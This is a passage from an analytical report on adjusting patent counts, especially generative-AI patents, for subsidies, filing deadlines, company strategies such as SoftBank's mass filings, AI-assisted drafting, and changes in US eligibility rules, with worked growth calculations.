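A subsidy works like a fee cut, but the elasticity formula fails when the subsidy covers the whole cost, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Many Chinese subsidies covered the whole cost or more. Shanghai introduced one of the first programmes in 1999, and by 2007 nearly every province had its own. Some refunded the fees for filing and examination, while others paid a reward when the office granted the patent.

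The tax system adds a second incentive. A company that the government recognises as a High and New Technology Enterprise pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, it needs intellectual property in its main products and more than 70 points out of 100 in an assessment that gives up to 30 points for intellectual property. A company with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan saves 1 million yuan a year, while the official fees for one invention application are about 3,500 yuan. Because the status expires after three years, companies have a reason to keep filing. They can also earn points with the cheaper utility models.

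In *Behind the recent surge of Chinese patenting* (2012), Xibao Li found that the provincial subsidy programmes played an important part in the growth of Chinese applications, and that the propensity to patent rose after provinces introduced them. In *Patent statistics* (2015), Dang and Motohashi matched patents to survey data on large and medium-sized industrial companies and estimated that subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30%.

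That is a large distortion of the level, but it explains only a modest part of the growth. Invention applications by Chinese residents rose from about 25,000 in 2000 to about 153,000 in 2007, a sixfold increase. If subsidies added 30% over the same years, they account for this share of it:

$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 6} = \frac{0.26}{1.79} \approx 15\%$$

Dang and Motohashi did not study small companies, universities or individuals. These groups may well have responded more strongly, in which case the share would be larger.

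### Whether subsidised filings reflect real invention

Chinese counts still carry information about innovation, so discarding them altogether would be a mistake. Dang and Motohashi found that companies with more patents also spent more on research and had better financial results. A subsidy can also help a small company protect a real invention that it could not otherwise afford to patent. Li's strongest evidence that subsidies supported real inventions is that the patent office granted a larger share of applications after the programmes began. If subsidies had mainly attracted worthless applications, that share should have fallen.

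There is reason to doubt the last argument, because Dang and Motohashi found that subsidies paid on grant led applicants to write narrower claims. Narrower claims overlap less with earlier inventions, so examiners are more likely to allow them, and the share of applications granted can rise while each patent protects less. The correlation with research spending is more convincing, but it shows only that companies that invent more also patent more, which could be true even if every company filed 30% too many applications.

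The Chinese government decided that too many patent applications had little substance. In January 2021 its patent office told local governments to end all subsidies for applications by the end of June that year, and to phase out those for grants by 2025. It also began a campaign against "abnormal" applications, which do not aim to protect a real invention, such as copies, applications with fabricated data, and bulk filings of trivial variations. In 2021 it flagged about 815,000 of them, and applicants withdrew most. Stricter rules followed in January 2024.

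If subsidies had inflated counts by 30%, removing them should have cut filings by about 23%. Instead, invention applications rose from about 1.5 million in 2020 to 1.8 million in 2024. Utility model grants, however, fell from about 3.1 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2023, though stricter review by the patent office may explain part of that drop. So subsidies may have mattered less for invention patents by 2020 than in the years Dang and Motohashi studied. It's also possible that the tax status and the remaining rewards for grants kept filings up, or that underlying growth offset the fall. To offset a 23% fall and still produce that rise, underlying growth would have had to be about 12% a year, which is not far above the growth of China's research spending in those years.

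Published Chinese patent families in generative AI grew 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. Given the publication lag, applicants filed most of these families between mid-2021 and mid-2024, after subsidies for applications had ended. Application subsidies therefore can't explain the acceleration, although they may have inflated counts in earlier years.

Correcting for subsidies can raise the estimate of growth in Chinese AI applications. Suppose the count doubles from 10,000 in 2020 to 20,000 in 2025, which is 15% a year. If subsidies inflated the 2020 figure by 30% and the 2025 figure not at all, the corrected 2020 figure is about 7,700, and growth was 21% a year. For the years when subsidy programmes were spreading, the correction lowers the growth estimate.

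Nobody has measured the effect for AI patents alone, so a forecaster should calculate growth twice, assuming a subsidy effect of 0% and then 30% in the earlier year, and report both results. International families are a useful check, though less reliable for provinces that also subsidised foreign applications.

The "abnormal" campaign affects filing totals and counts of published families differently. An application withdrawn before publication can still appear in a filing total, but it never enters a count of published families. The two series can therefore diverge after 2021 without any change in what Chinese companies invented.

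### Rushes before a deadline

Applicants who know that a rule will become less favorable on a certain day file before that day. This moves applications from the later period into the earlier one, and can distort the growth rate by about twice the share of applications moved. If an office normally gets 100 applications a year and applicants file five of them a year early, it gets 105 and then 95. Growth in filings is 5%, then −9.5%, then 5.3% as the count returns to 100, even though the rate of invention hasn't changed.

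Applicants rushed to file before fees rose on October 1, 1982. Applications that led to patents peaked in September and dropped in October. The government's fiscal year also begins on October 1, so the whole rush fell into fiscal 1982 and the whole trough into fiscal 1983. The distortion is therefore largest in fiscal-year figures.

Changes in the law created two later deadlines. On June 8, 1995, the United States changed the patent term from seventeen years after grant to twenty years after filing. Applications filed before that day got whichever term was longer, so filing early was valuable to applicants who expected a slow examination. On March 16, 2013, the United States switched from giving priority to the first person to invent to giving it, in most cases, to the first inventor to file. Applicants rushed to file under the old rules, and filings fell back in April.

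| Deadline | Applications in the year of the rush | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982, higher fees | 116,052 | 96,847 (−17%) | 109,010 (+13%) |
| June 1995, new patent term | 212,377 | 195,187 (−8%) | 215,257 (+10%) |
| March 2013, first inventor to file | 571,612 | 578,802 (+1%) | 589,410 (+2%) |

The first row uses fiscal years and the others calendar years for ordinary (utility) applications. The 2013 rush hardly shows in the annual counts, partly because March and the months after it fall in the same calendar year. Many applicants filed provisional applications and replaced them with full ones up to a year later, so some of the rush reached the statistics only in early 2014.

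The effect of the 2013 deadline is also hard to isolate because a new fee schedule took effect three days later. A drop in filings in April 2013 could come from the new law, from higher fees or from applicants having already filed early. USPTO's forecasts for that fee change assumed that some applicants would pay before the rates went up, according to its *Description of Elasticity Estimates*.

*USPTO's New Continuation Fees Prompt Strategic Shifts and Raise Pendency Concerns*, by the law firm Stites & Harbison, reports a significant uptick in filings before the January 2025 fees took effect, but gives no figures. Applicants with late continuations had the most to gain from filing early. The office publishes these applications within months, well before new inventions filed in the same week, because their earliest filing date is already years old. A count by publication date could therefore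 show a bump in mid-2025 that consists largely of old inventions.

### When to average and when to drop the window

Averaging the affected years works if the deadline changed the timing of applications but not their number. USPTO applications rose from 189,857 in 1994 to 215,257 in 1997, an average of 4.3% a year. At that rate, 1995 and 1996 would have averaged about 202,000. They actually averaged about 204,000, less than 1% higher, even though 1995 was 7% above the steady-growth path and 1996 was 5% below it. Replacing both years with their average removes nearly all of the distortion.

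If the deadline also brought a lasting change, such as a higher fee, averaging over both years hides its effect. It is better to drop the months around the deadline and compare the same calendar months before and after it, so that seasonal patterns cancel out. For the 2025 fees, an analyst could leave out October 2024 to June 2025 and compare July to September 2025 with the same months of 2024. The difference then reflects both the fee and a year of ordinary growth. A control class from another technology can't separate the two, because it faces the same fees, so the analyst has to estimate ordinary growth from the trend in earlier years.

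The right window depends on how far ahead applicants could plan. USPTO published the 2025 fees two months before they took effect but had proposed them in April 2024, so some applicants could have started early. Monthly counts show when the rush begins and when the trough ends. If the excess before the deadline is about as large as the shortfall after it, applicants only changed when they filed. A shortfall that continues well after it has offset the excess suggests that applicants never filed some applications.

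## Correct filing counts for company strategy

Companies can change how much they file without any change in fees or law. These shifts are harder to date than a fee rise because companies rarely announce them. A single large filer can move a national series. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, had almost no published patent families in generative AI before 2025. By the end of that year it was the world's largest holder, and its filings made up about 16% of the worldwide increase.

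### Why companies file more or less for the same inventions

Some companies file patents to gain bargaining power, as chip makers did when they built up large portfolios. Such portfolios can also earn money through licensing and sales. 박 (2026), in *[기고] 소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, a ZDNet Korea column by a professor surnamed Park, argues that SoftBank must have had both in mind when it expanded its filings.

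Other companies file to stop anyone else from patenting an idea. Examiners can't allow a claim to something already public, so a research paper or blog post works as well as a patent application. Only the application adds to the filing count, even if the company never means to pursue it.

Companies also use continuations strategically. By keeping an application open, a company can write new claims years later to cover products that competitors have since launched. Companies also seek patents for publicity. NTT DATA (2025), a Japanese IT services company, announced that in 2023 and 2024 it "filed, applied for or was granted" 509 AI patents, 149 of them on generative AI, and presented them as a way to build trust. An application filed in 2023 and granted in 2024 could be counted twice under that description, so a forecaster shouldn't mix such figures with an official series.

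Secrecy and open publication lower the count. Counting patent families removes most continuations but doesn't correct for the other motives, because each application filed on a separate idea for bargaining or defense starts its own family.

### How SoftBank's filings arose

WIPO credits SoftBank with 2,985 generative AI patent families from 2014 to 2025, virtually all of them filed in 2023 and published in 2025. They began with SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, who reported in a July 2023 letter to shareholders, *CEO Message* (Son, 2023), that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months, mostly on AI that surpasses human intelligence. Ideas often came to him during sleep, and he would write them in a notebook, photograph the page and send it to a team. He expected that "most of them will turn out to be duds" but that a few would be gems.

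Son also used ChatGPT to develop ideas. *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears* (Shin 2023, Fortune) describes him pitching an idea to the chatbot, taking its feedback and repeating the exchange several dozen times until it praised the idea as feasible. Staff stood by around the clock to receive the results. According to a Financial Times column that Today in the Markets reposted as *Is Masayoshi Son's turn as inventor-in-chief really good for SoftBank?*, the staff on these shifts included patent agents, and Son was aiming for 1,000 inventions by the end of the year. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* adds that he had staffed five offices to file the patents.

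Even 1,000 inventions would account for only a third of the 2,985 families. Most of the others probably came from a staff contest. In May and June 2023 SoftBank asked employees across the group for ideas on using generative AI, and according to Son's letter it collected about 52,000 in ten days. One idea in seventeen would have been enough to produce all 2,985 families. Son doesn't mention patents in connection with the contest, so the link is an inference, but the dates fit. Applications published in 2025 after the usual eighteen months had a first filing date of July 2023 or later, just after the contest. Most of what SoftBank filed on Son's ideas before July 2023 would have been published by the end of 2024.

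In autumn 2025 SoftBank ran another contest, inviting students in Japan to submit ideas for using generative AI, with no limit on entries. Under the rules (SoftBank, 2025), entrants hand over the right to a patent when they enter, and the company's patent staff may then file an application. The company can add examples to the application, and the student named as inventor does not review the text. SoftBank decides later whether to ask the patent office to examine it. In December 2025 SoftBank still described staff contests as part of its AI programme, so the supply of ideas continues.

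The law firm Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counted 252 published SoftBank applications in Japan in 2023 and 10,600 in 2025. Toyota, the largest applicant in 2024, had 5,825 that year. Generative AI accounts for only part of SoftBank's increase. About 88% of its publications from 2025 and 2026 carry the classification code G06Q, which covers computing for business, finance and administration, and only 15% carry G06F, the code for general data processing. Most of these applications therefore seem to describe business uses of AI rather than improvements to AI itself.

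Park presumes that a substantial part of SoftBank's filings are defensive, meant only to put ideas on the public record. The share of filings that SoftBank pays to have examined will be a better indication of how many of these ideas it wants as patents. Applicants in Japan must request examination within three years of filing or the application lapses, so the deadlines for the filings from late 2023 fall in late 2026.

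### Growth without SoftBank

The number of generative AI families published worldwide doubled in 2025. Removing SoftBank's from that year's total gives:

$$\frac{37{,}808}{18{,}862} - 1 \approx 100\% \qquad\qquad \frac{37{,}808 - 2{,}985}{18{,}862} - 1 \approx 85\%$$

The company's share of the year's increase is:

$$\frac{2{,}985}{37{,}808 - 18{,}862} \approx 16\%$$

This treats all 2,985 as publications of 2025. If a tenth of them came out in 2024 instead, growth without SoftBank would be 89%.

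| | With SoftBank | Without SoftBank |
|---|---|---|
| World growth, 2025 | 100% | 85% |
| World growth per year, 2023–2025 | 64% | 58% |
| Growth per year, inventors in Japan, 2023–2025 | 210% | 46% |
| International share of families, 2025 | 8.7% | 9.5% |

The third row assumes that all of SoftBank's inventors are in Japan, and the last row assumes that the company filed none of these families abroad. Japan's figure changes most. In WIPO's data, Japan overtakes South Korea as the third-largest source of generative AI patents and has the fastest growth of any leading country. Without SoftBank, Japan's growth falls below China's 64%.

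Without SoftBank's filings, worldwide growth is still 85%, up sharply from about 35% in 2024, so most of the doubling has other causes. SoftBank also explains less than one of the five percentage points by which the international share fell between 2023 and 2025.

SoftBank's effect will probably be larger in the 2026 figures. The Japanese office had published 18,315 of its applications that year by August, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. The 2,985 generative AI families that WIPO counted for SoftBank are about 28% of the company's publications in 2025. At the same ratio, SoftBank would have added over 5,000 such families in 2026 by August. Even if every other applicant published only as many as in 2025, that would raise the worldwide total by about 6%.

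### The laboratories at the frontier

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest publicly available AI models. The next table shows that their patent holdings bear little relation to model quality. The figures for Tencent, Ping An and Baidu come from IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026), and the others come from WIPO.

| Owner | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 | Published in 2024 or 2025 |
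|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | nearly all |
| Tencent | 2,702 | – |
| Ping An (insurance) | 2,240 | – |
| Baidu | 1,902 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | 640 |
| Microsoft | 865 | – |
| IBM | 821 | 220 |
| China Southern Power Grid | 622 | – |
| Nvidia | 497 | 333 |
| OpenAI | 35 (filings) | – |

An insurer has twice as many patent families as Google, and SoftBank has about 85 times as many families as OpenAI has filings. OpenAI's count of 35 filings is somewhat too low because it dates from late 2025 and omits applications not yet published. Even if the true number were several times as large, OpenAI would still have far fewer than a Chinese electricity grid operator.

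WIPO reports that OpenAI's patents cover product features, such as interfaces, code generation and text editing, and seldom the design of the underlying models. The older surveys found the same gap between products and processes in manufacturing. In 2024 OpenAI also pledged to use its patents only defensively, so it has little reason to build a portfolio for licensing income.

Alphabet is the largest American owner, and its total presumably includes Google DeepMind's patents. WIPO gives no figure for Anthropic, and the company doesn't seem to have published a patent policy. The comparison is therefore mainly between OpenAI and Google, which are close in capability, though Google has about thirty times as many patents.

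WIPO takes OpenAI's small portfolio as a sign that the company relies on trade secrets and speed. That is reasonable, but it is inferred from the portfolio's size, and it describes what OpenAI has done from the start. The evidence for a shift towards secrecy is weaker. OpenAI's portfolio has grown since WIPO's 2024 report, and Alphabet published 59% of its patent families in 2024 and 2025, compared with a little over half for all owners. However, nearly all of those families date from before mid-2024. If the laboratories have become more secretive since then, published applications would only now be starting to show it.

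Correcting the total for this secrecy would change it very little. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each published 640 families in 2024 and 2025, as Alphabet did, the world total for those two years would have been about 2% higher. SoftBank's filings changed it by more than twice as much. A patent total would therefore barely reflect the work of the leading laboratories even if they patented as much as Google does.

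### AI-assisted drafting

Language models can now draft the description and claims of a patent application, search for earlier inventions and analyse a portfolio. Park argues that filing on SoftBank's scale once took many people and a lot of time but is now quick, and that other companies will follow. Park also cites a report that many more individuals in South Korea are filing with AI and without an attorney in 2026. Park's column gives no numbers for either trend, and there seem to be no reliable estimates yet of how many applications AI tools have added.

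SoftBank is weaker evidence for this than Park suggests. Son used ChatGPT to test ideas, but none of the 2023 accounts mention it being used to write the applications. The five offices and the patent agents on night shift suggest that people did much of the drafting.

Cheaper drafting should still raise filings, for the same reason that lower fees do. Suppose that an application costs a company $10,000, of which $2,000 is official fees and $8,000 is drafting and attorney work, and that AI cuts the $8,000 to $2,000. The total falls to 40% of what it was. The American fee rise of 1982 implied an elasticity of about −0.4 once attorney costs are included, which gives:

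$$0.4^{-0.4} \approx 1.44$$

The company would file 44% more applications on the same inventions. If AI only halved the drafting cost, the increase would be 23% by the same formula. Spread over three years, these increases would add about 13% and 7% a year to filing growth. They are only a rough guide to how large the effect could be, because the dollar amounts are invented and the 1982 response may not apply to a fall in costs this large.

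US data suggest that little of this had happened by late 2025. Filings were growing only 2% a year. The January fee rise could have hidden a few more percentage points of growth, but is unlikely to have hidden 20 or 40. In Japan, applications rose 16.8% between 2024 and 2025, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. SoftBank's filings may account for part of that rise, and Japan's patent office will not finish publishing the 2025 applications until mid-2027.

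AI drafting tools let advances in AI raise patent counts directly, which complicates forecasters' usual assumption that patents record the inventions behind those advances. A better model makes applications cheaper to write and helps people come up with ideas to file, so the count rises after the model's release even if researchers invent nothing more. The patent series would then correlate well with AI progress but lag it by the time companies take to adopt the tools plus the eighteen-month publication delay. It could keep rising for years after progress had stopped, as more companies adopted existing tools.

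AI tools can draft an application for a pump about as well as one for a neural network, so cheaper drafting should also raise filings in mechanical engineering, which can serve as a control class. Subtracting that class's growth beyond its earlier trend from the growth in AI patents removes the part that the two fields share. Software companies probably adopt these tools earlier than pump makers, in which case the subtraction removes too little.

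### Checks on a filing series

Measuring concentration by applicant in the yearly increase as well as in the total shows which companies account for the growth. SoftBank accounts for only about 3% of all generative AI patent families since 2014, but 8% of those published in 2025 and 16% of that year's increase. A table of the largest owners would list SoftBank as one of several big holders without showing its effect on the growth rate, which no other owner is known to have matched.

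The number of applications per named inventor indicates how a company produces its filings. A research group that suddenly files three times as much with the same people has probably changed its filing policy or its drafting tools. This check would catch Son's sessions, which put hundreds of ideas under one name, but not a staff contest, which spreads the filings over thousands of people with perhaps one application each. A contest would show up in the number of the company's inventors who have never appeared on a patent before, and in the number of inventors relative to the size of its research staff.

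The continuation share, c, is the fraction of applications that follow up earlier ones. If Q is the filing count, the growth in new filings is:

$$\Delta \ln Q_{\text{new}} = \Delta \ln Q + \Delta \ln(1 - c)$$

The USPTO's estimates for its 2025 fee on late follow-up applications imply that about a third of all American applications are continuations or similar filings. If annual AI applications grow from 10,000 to 11,000 while the share of such filings rises from 33% to 38%, new filings grow from 6,700 to 6,820. Total applications have then grown by 10%, but new filings by only 1.8%. Analysts who already count patent families can skip this check.

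The last check is to recalculate growth without the largest filers. Leaving out only the companies that grew fastest always lowers the result, so the rule for leaving companies out has to treat rises and falls alike, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the data. One such rule is to drop, from both years, any applicant responsible for more than 5% of the total change in either direction. For generative AI in 2025, that threshold is about 950 patent families. SoftBank's change is more than three times the threshold, so it is dropped. Alphabet and Nvidia stay in because neither published 950 families in 2024 and 2025 combined.

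Invention is often concentrated in a few companies, so a rule that removes the largest filers could remove one that has made a real breakthrough. This is a good reason to publish counts both with and without these companies, and to treat a large number of filings only as a reason to investigate. The case against SoftBank's filings rests on their origins and subject matter. Son expected most of the ideas to fail, a ten-day contest probably produced many others, and most of the company's applications concern business methods.

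A forecaster who is unsure can also count the filings in part. If w is the weight given to each SoftBank family, between 0 and 1, growth in 2025 is:

$$g(w) = \frac{34{,}823 + 2{,}985\,w}{18{,}862} - 1$$

Giving SoftBank's filings a weight of 0.1 puts growth at 86%, and a weight of 0.5 puts it at 93%. Growth more than doubled from 35% in 2024 at any weight, so the treatment of SoftBank hardly affects that finding. It does decide the answer for Japan, where the forecaster should wait for the examination requests. If SoftBank requests examination of most of its 2023 applications and the patent office allows a normal share of them, the weight should go up. The filings are already some evidence of how eagerly a large company expects businesses to use AI, so a forecaster studying adoption could reasonably keep them in.

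## Measure the effect of a change in eligibility rules

Fees, subsidies and company strategy mostly change how many applications a patent office receives. A change in eligibility rules also affects applications already waiting there, so it can change s, the share allowed, within months. AI is unusually exposed to such changes because so much of it is software and mathematics.

### The test and two machine-learning claims

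The American test comes from two Supreme Court rulings, *Mayo* (2012), on a medical test, and *Alice* (2014), on settling financial trades by computer through a middleman. USPTO examiners apply it in four steps:

1. Is the claim a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter? If not, it fails.
2. Does it include an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon? If not, it passes.
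3. Does the rest of the claim put the idea to practical use, for example by improving a technology? If so, it passes.
4. If not, does the claim add an inventive concept that amounts to significantly more than the idea? If so, it passes, and otherwise it fails.

The USPTO added the third step in 2019. Courts ask instead whether the claim as a whole is "directed to" an abstract idea.

Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes a broadcaster shows in which region. In *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held them ineligible. The court accepted that the claims were processes, but it found that scheduling by analysing data is an abstract idea and that the patents relied on ordinary models and training methods. Applying those models to a new kind of data did not improve machine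 learning, and running them on standard computers added no inventive concept.

The passing claim comes from *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), a USPTO appeal over a Google DeepMind application. The claim covers training one model on several tasks in turn while preserving its skill at the earlier ones. It includes a mathematical calculation, so it doesn't pass at the second step. But as Sterne Kessler's *PTAB Year in Review* explains, the panel found the claim eligible because it improves how the model itself works.

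Many claims fall between these two, and the outcome can depend on when the claim is examined. Whalen and Zingg's *Innovating under Uncertainty* describes an application called "Active Machine Learning", which an examiner rejected in August 2018, reasoning that updating a model only turns data into other data. Microsoft received a patent with that title in 2019, after the office had changed its guidance, though Microsoft may also have amended the claims.

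### Eligibility events from 2014 to 2026

The Supreme Court decided *Alice* on June 19, 2014, and six days later the USPTO sent its examiners instructions for applying it. In April 2018, after the Federal Circuit's ruling in *Berkheimer v. HP*, the USPTO issued a memorandum requiring examiners to give evidence for any finding that part of a claim is routine and conventional.

In its January 2019 guidance, under director Andrei Iancu, the patent office went much further. It limited which ideas count as abstract, added the practical-use step, and told examiners to stop reasoning by loose analogy to earlier court cases. No court had required these changes. In July 2024 the office added worked examples on AI claims but kept the same steps.

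After *Recentive*, the USPTO's next change was a five-page memorandum sent on August 4, 2025, to three examining divisions that handle many AI applications. According to Temple Law School's *Navigating Patent Eligibility in the Age of AI* (2026), it told examiners not to treat work that nobody could practically do in their head, such as complex neural network operations, as a "mental process". Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Memorandum Reminding Examiners Regarding Subject Matter Eligibility Evaluation* (2025) notes that the memorandum was expressly "not intended to announce any new USPTO practice or procedure".

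John Squires became director of the US patent office in September 2025 and within about a week wrote the *Desjardins* decision, which overturned a rejection raised by the office's appeal board. The office made the decision binding on the board in November and issued three memoranda in December. Haynes Boone's *USPTO’s New Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance and Best Practices* summarises them. Two cover declarations, which are sworn evidence that an applicant can submit to show that an invention is eligible. The third adds *Desjardins* to the examiners' manual. The office updated its advice on declarations in April 2026, and Rogitz (2026), in *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*, took this as a signal that declarations are working.

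The courts have not followed the patent office, and the Federal Circuit gives its guidance no deference, so a patent that an examiner allows can still fail in a lawsuit. In the summer of 2026, Banner Witcoff's *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* (2026) described another Federal Circuit decision reinforcing the limits on AI claims. *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that in September the court threw out claims on calculating profitability that a lower court had upheld. The court sometimes rules the other way, as in July, when it revived part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames, according to *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents* (Esfandiari, 2026).

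The Supreme Court declined two more eligibility appeals on November 16, 2026 (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*), so any large change in the law itself would probably have to come from Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in July, and *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026) argued for legislation.

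### The USPTO economists' study

*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020) measured how the first three changes affected examiners. The study compared 33 technology classes whose patents had come up in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 classes whose patents had not come up in any eligibility case. The measure was whether an application's first office action included an eligibility rejection.

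| Classes | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 affected classes | 21.1% | 28.3% | +7.2 points |
| 382 other classes | 5.4% | 6.2% | +0.8 points |

The two changes differ by about 6.5 points. After adjusting for the month, the class, the examiner and the breadth of the claims, the researchers estimated the effect of *Alice* at 4.66 points. Using the same method, they found that the 2018 memorandum lowered the rejection rate by 1.57 points and the 2019 guidance lowered it by 11.6 points.

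The better-known figures, a 31% rise after *Alice* and a 25% fall after the 2019 guidance, are relative changes. With T for the rejection rate in the affected classes and C for the rate in the others, the 31% is:

$$\frac{(T_{\text{Dec 2015}} - T_{\text{May 2014}}) - (C_{\text{Dec 2015}} - C_{\text{May 2014}})}{T_{\text{May 2014}}}$$

A 31% rise followed by a 25% fall leaves the rejection rate almost where it began, since 1.31 × 0.75 is 0.98. USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) similarly concluded that the two later changes "largely reversed" the effects of the ruling. In percentage points, however, the 2019 fall was two and a half times the rise after *Alice*. If the 25% and the 11.6 points describe the same fall, the rejection rate before it was about 46%, far above the 28.3% in the table. The rate had probably kept rising between 2015 and 2018, so a forecaster should use the estimates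 in points and not assume that the changes cancel out.

The study's design is good. It included only applications filed before each change, so applicants couldn't have written them with the new rule in mind. The two groups followed the same trend for a year and a half before *Alice*, except for slight differences in two months. Rejections for obviousness, unclear claims or lack of novelty did not jump, so a general change in strictness is unlikely.

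The chosen classes are poorly suited to measuring the effect on AI. The 33 include image analysis and speech processing, but also elevators and drilling, which probably dilutes the effect. They leave out class 706, the old American class for artificial intelligence, which presumably ended up in the comparison group.

Whalen and Zingg studied rejection data on 5,806 class 706 applications filed from 2008 to 2016. The share that received an eligibility rejection did not change significantly. Among applications with an eligibility rejection, about 40% of those filed in 2014 became patents, compared with about 80% in other years, and the rate recovered quickly for later filings. The grant rate also fell for 2014 filings without an eligibility rejection, so *Alice* can't fully explain the drop.

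Companies reported much larger effects. Whalen and Zingg cite congressional testimony in which Nokia said its eligibility rejections for AI had increased by about 50%. Another estimate put the rise for AI patents overall at nearly fourfold. A company's rejection rate also depends on what it chose to file, so the class-wide data are the better guide.

### Examiners' rejections from 2010 to 2026

The USPTO study ends in January 2020. *Sixteen Years of §101* (Crouch, 2026) covers several million rejections from January 2010 to early 2026. Crouch found the office's own labels incomplete, so he wrote a program that searches the text of each rejection for eligibility language. He reports the monthly share of rejections, first or final, that include an eligibility rejection.

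Crouch's eligibility rejection rates aren't comparable with those of Toole and Pairolero, because Crouch divides by first office actions that are rejections, while Toole and Pairolero divide by all first office actions, including allowances. If examiners issue 100 first actions, of which 85 are rejections and 34 raise eligibility, the rate is 40% by Crouch's method and 34% by Toole and Pairolero's. A forecaster who joined the two series would create a false jump.

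Crouch's overall series hardly moved after *Mayo*, jumped at once after *Alice*, and dropped almost vertically after the 2019 guidance. It rose again from 2021, although the 2019 framework stayed in force. The AI examples of July 2024 came too late to have started the rise. Crouch checked whether more filing in risky fields explained the rise and found that it didn't. Crouch thinks the more likely cause is the change of leadership from Iancu, who had pushed rejections down, to directors who accepted closer scrutiny.

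The units that examine business methods, such as finance and e-commerce, show the same pattern at a much higher level:

| Period | Rejections that include an eligibility rejection |
|---|---|
| Before *Alice* | 30–40% |
| After *Alice* | about 90% |
| After the 2019 guidance | about 50% |
| Later drift, 2021 to 2025 | high 50s |

In Squires' first months, eligibility rejections across all technologies fell only slightly from their recent peak. This matched what patent lawyers had told Crouch, that examiners were not backing down.

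### The appeal board under Squires

The change was much larger at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO tribunal where applicants can appeal a rejection. Borella and DeGroft, at the law firm MBHB, counted 977 decisions on eligibility appeals in 2025. The board upheld the rejection of at least one claim in 88.3% of them from January to September and in 75.4% from October to December. In the computing division, which examines most AI software, the share fell to 48.3% in the last quarter, after staying between 75% and 86% for years.

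The overall fall of 13 points is too large to be chance. The yearly total implies about 260 decisions in the last quarter, and with samples of that size the fall is more than four standard errors. The computing figure of 48.3% is much less certain, because it could come from as few as 29 decisions, which would give it a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

A separate count in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (Crouch, 2026) found that the share of eligibility rejections that the board reversed rose from 8–12% to 18% in October and 29% in November. In one October 2025 case, the board demanded evidence that part of a claim was routine, which examiners had been supposed to provide since 2018.

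The last-quarter affirmance rate of 75.4% brought eligibility appeals roughly in line with the average for all kinds of rejection. USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics* (2026) lists 61.3% of decisions in May 2026 as fully affirmed and 8.0% as partly affirmed, about 69% together.

Even so, the board's decisions have little direct effect on the number of patents. If it had upheld the rejection in 75.4% of the 977 appeals instead of 88.3%, about 126 more applicants would have won. The office receives about 475,000 applications a year. A forecaster who looked only at the appeal figures could overestimate how much easier it had become to get an AI patent.

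### Dating the break and sizing it

A forecaster dating a break in a patent series should start from the day the patent office changed what examiners do, then check that their rejections changed.

| Date | Event | Effect on examiners |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Mayo* ruling | Almost none |
| June 2014 | *Alice* ruling, with office instructions within a week | Up 4.7 points in affected classes |
| April 2018 | Memorandum on evidence | Down 1.6 points in affected classes |
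| January 2019 | New guidance and training | Down 11.6 points in affected classes |
| 2021 to mid-2025 | Same steps as in 2019, with AI examples added in July 2024 | Gradual rise |
| August to December 2025 | Reminder memorandum, *Desjardins*, declarations | Small dip by early 2026 |

The table omits *Recentive* because nobody seems to have estimated its separate effect on examiners. The decision came during the gradual rise, four months before the August memorandum.

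Crouch concludes that examiners respond to guidance and training more than to appeal decisions or directors' speeches. The 2019 drop is the strongest evidence for this, because the law had not changed. The contrast between *Mayo* and *Alice* is weaker evidence, because *Mayo* concerned medicine, so software examiners had less reason to react to it. The memoranda of 2018 and August 2025 were also guidance, but the 2018 one had a small effect, and any effect of the 2025 one is hard to see. The effect of guidance seems to depend on whether it changes the steps that examiners follow and comes with training.

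The effect of Squires' changes may be larger than the early data suggest. Applicants usually submit a declaration in answer to a first rejection, so the declaration's effect appears in later office actions and grants, months after the December 2025 memoranda. Office actions from the second half of 2026 would be a fairer test. The effect on grants could take from a few months to a year and a half to appear, because the applicant must answer, the examiner must reconsider and the office must issue the patent.

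A rough formula converts a change in rejections into a change in the share allowed:

$$\Delta s \approx -\Delta r \times d$$

Here r is the share of applications that receive an eligibility rejection, and d is how much such a rejection lowers the chance of a patent. No study measures d well. I use 10 points as a guess for a normal year and 40 points as an extreme, which Whalen and Zingg's figures for 2014 suggest. The 11.6-point fall in r then raises s by 1.2 to 4.6 points. If s was 70% before, this is a one-time rise in grants of 2% to 7%, which is small next to the 29% average yearly growth of the AI Index's patent count from 2010 to 2024. In business-method units, where the rejection share fell by about 40 points, the same calculation gives 4 to 16 points, so a count that includes many AI applications in finance and commerce needs a larger correction.

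A model with a single step in January 2019 would miss the slow rise in the rejection rate after 2021, when examiners were becoming stricter. Including the monthly rejection rate for the units that examine the counted applications, rather than relying on dates alone, captures both the sudden changes and the gradual rise.

### How applicants change what they file

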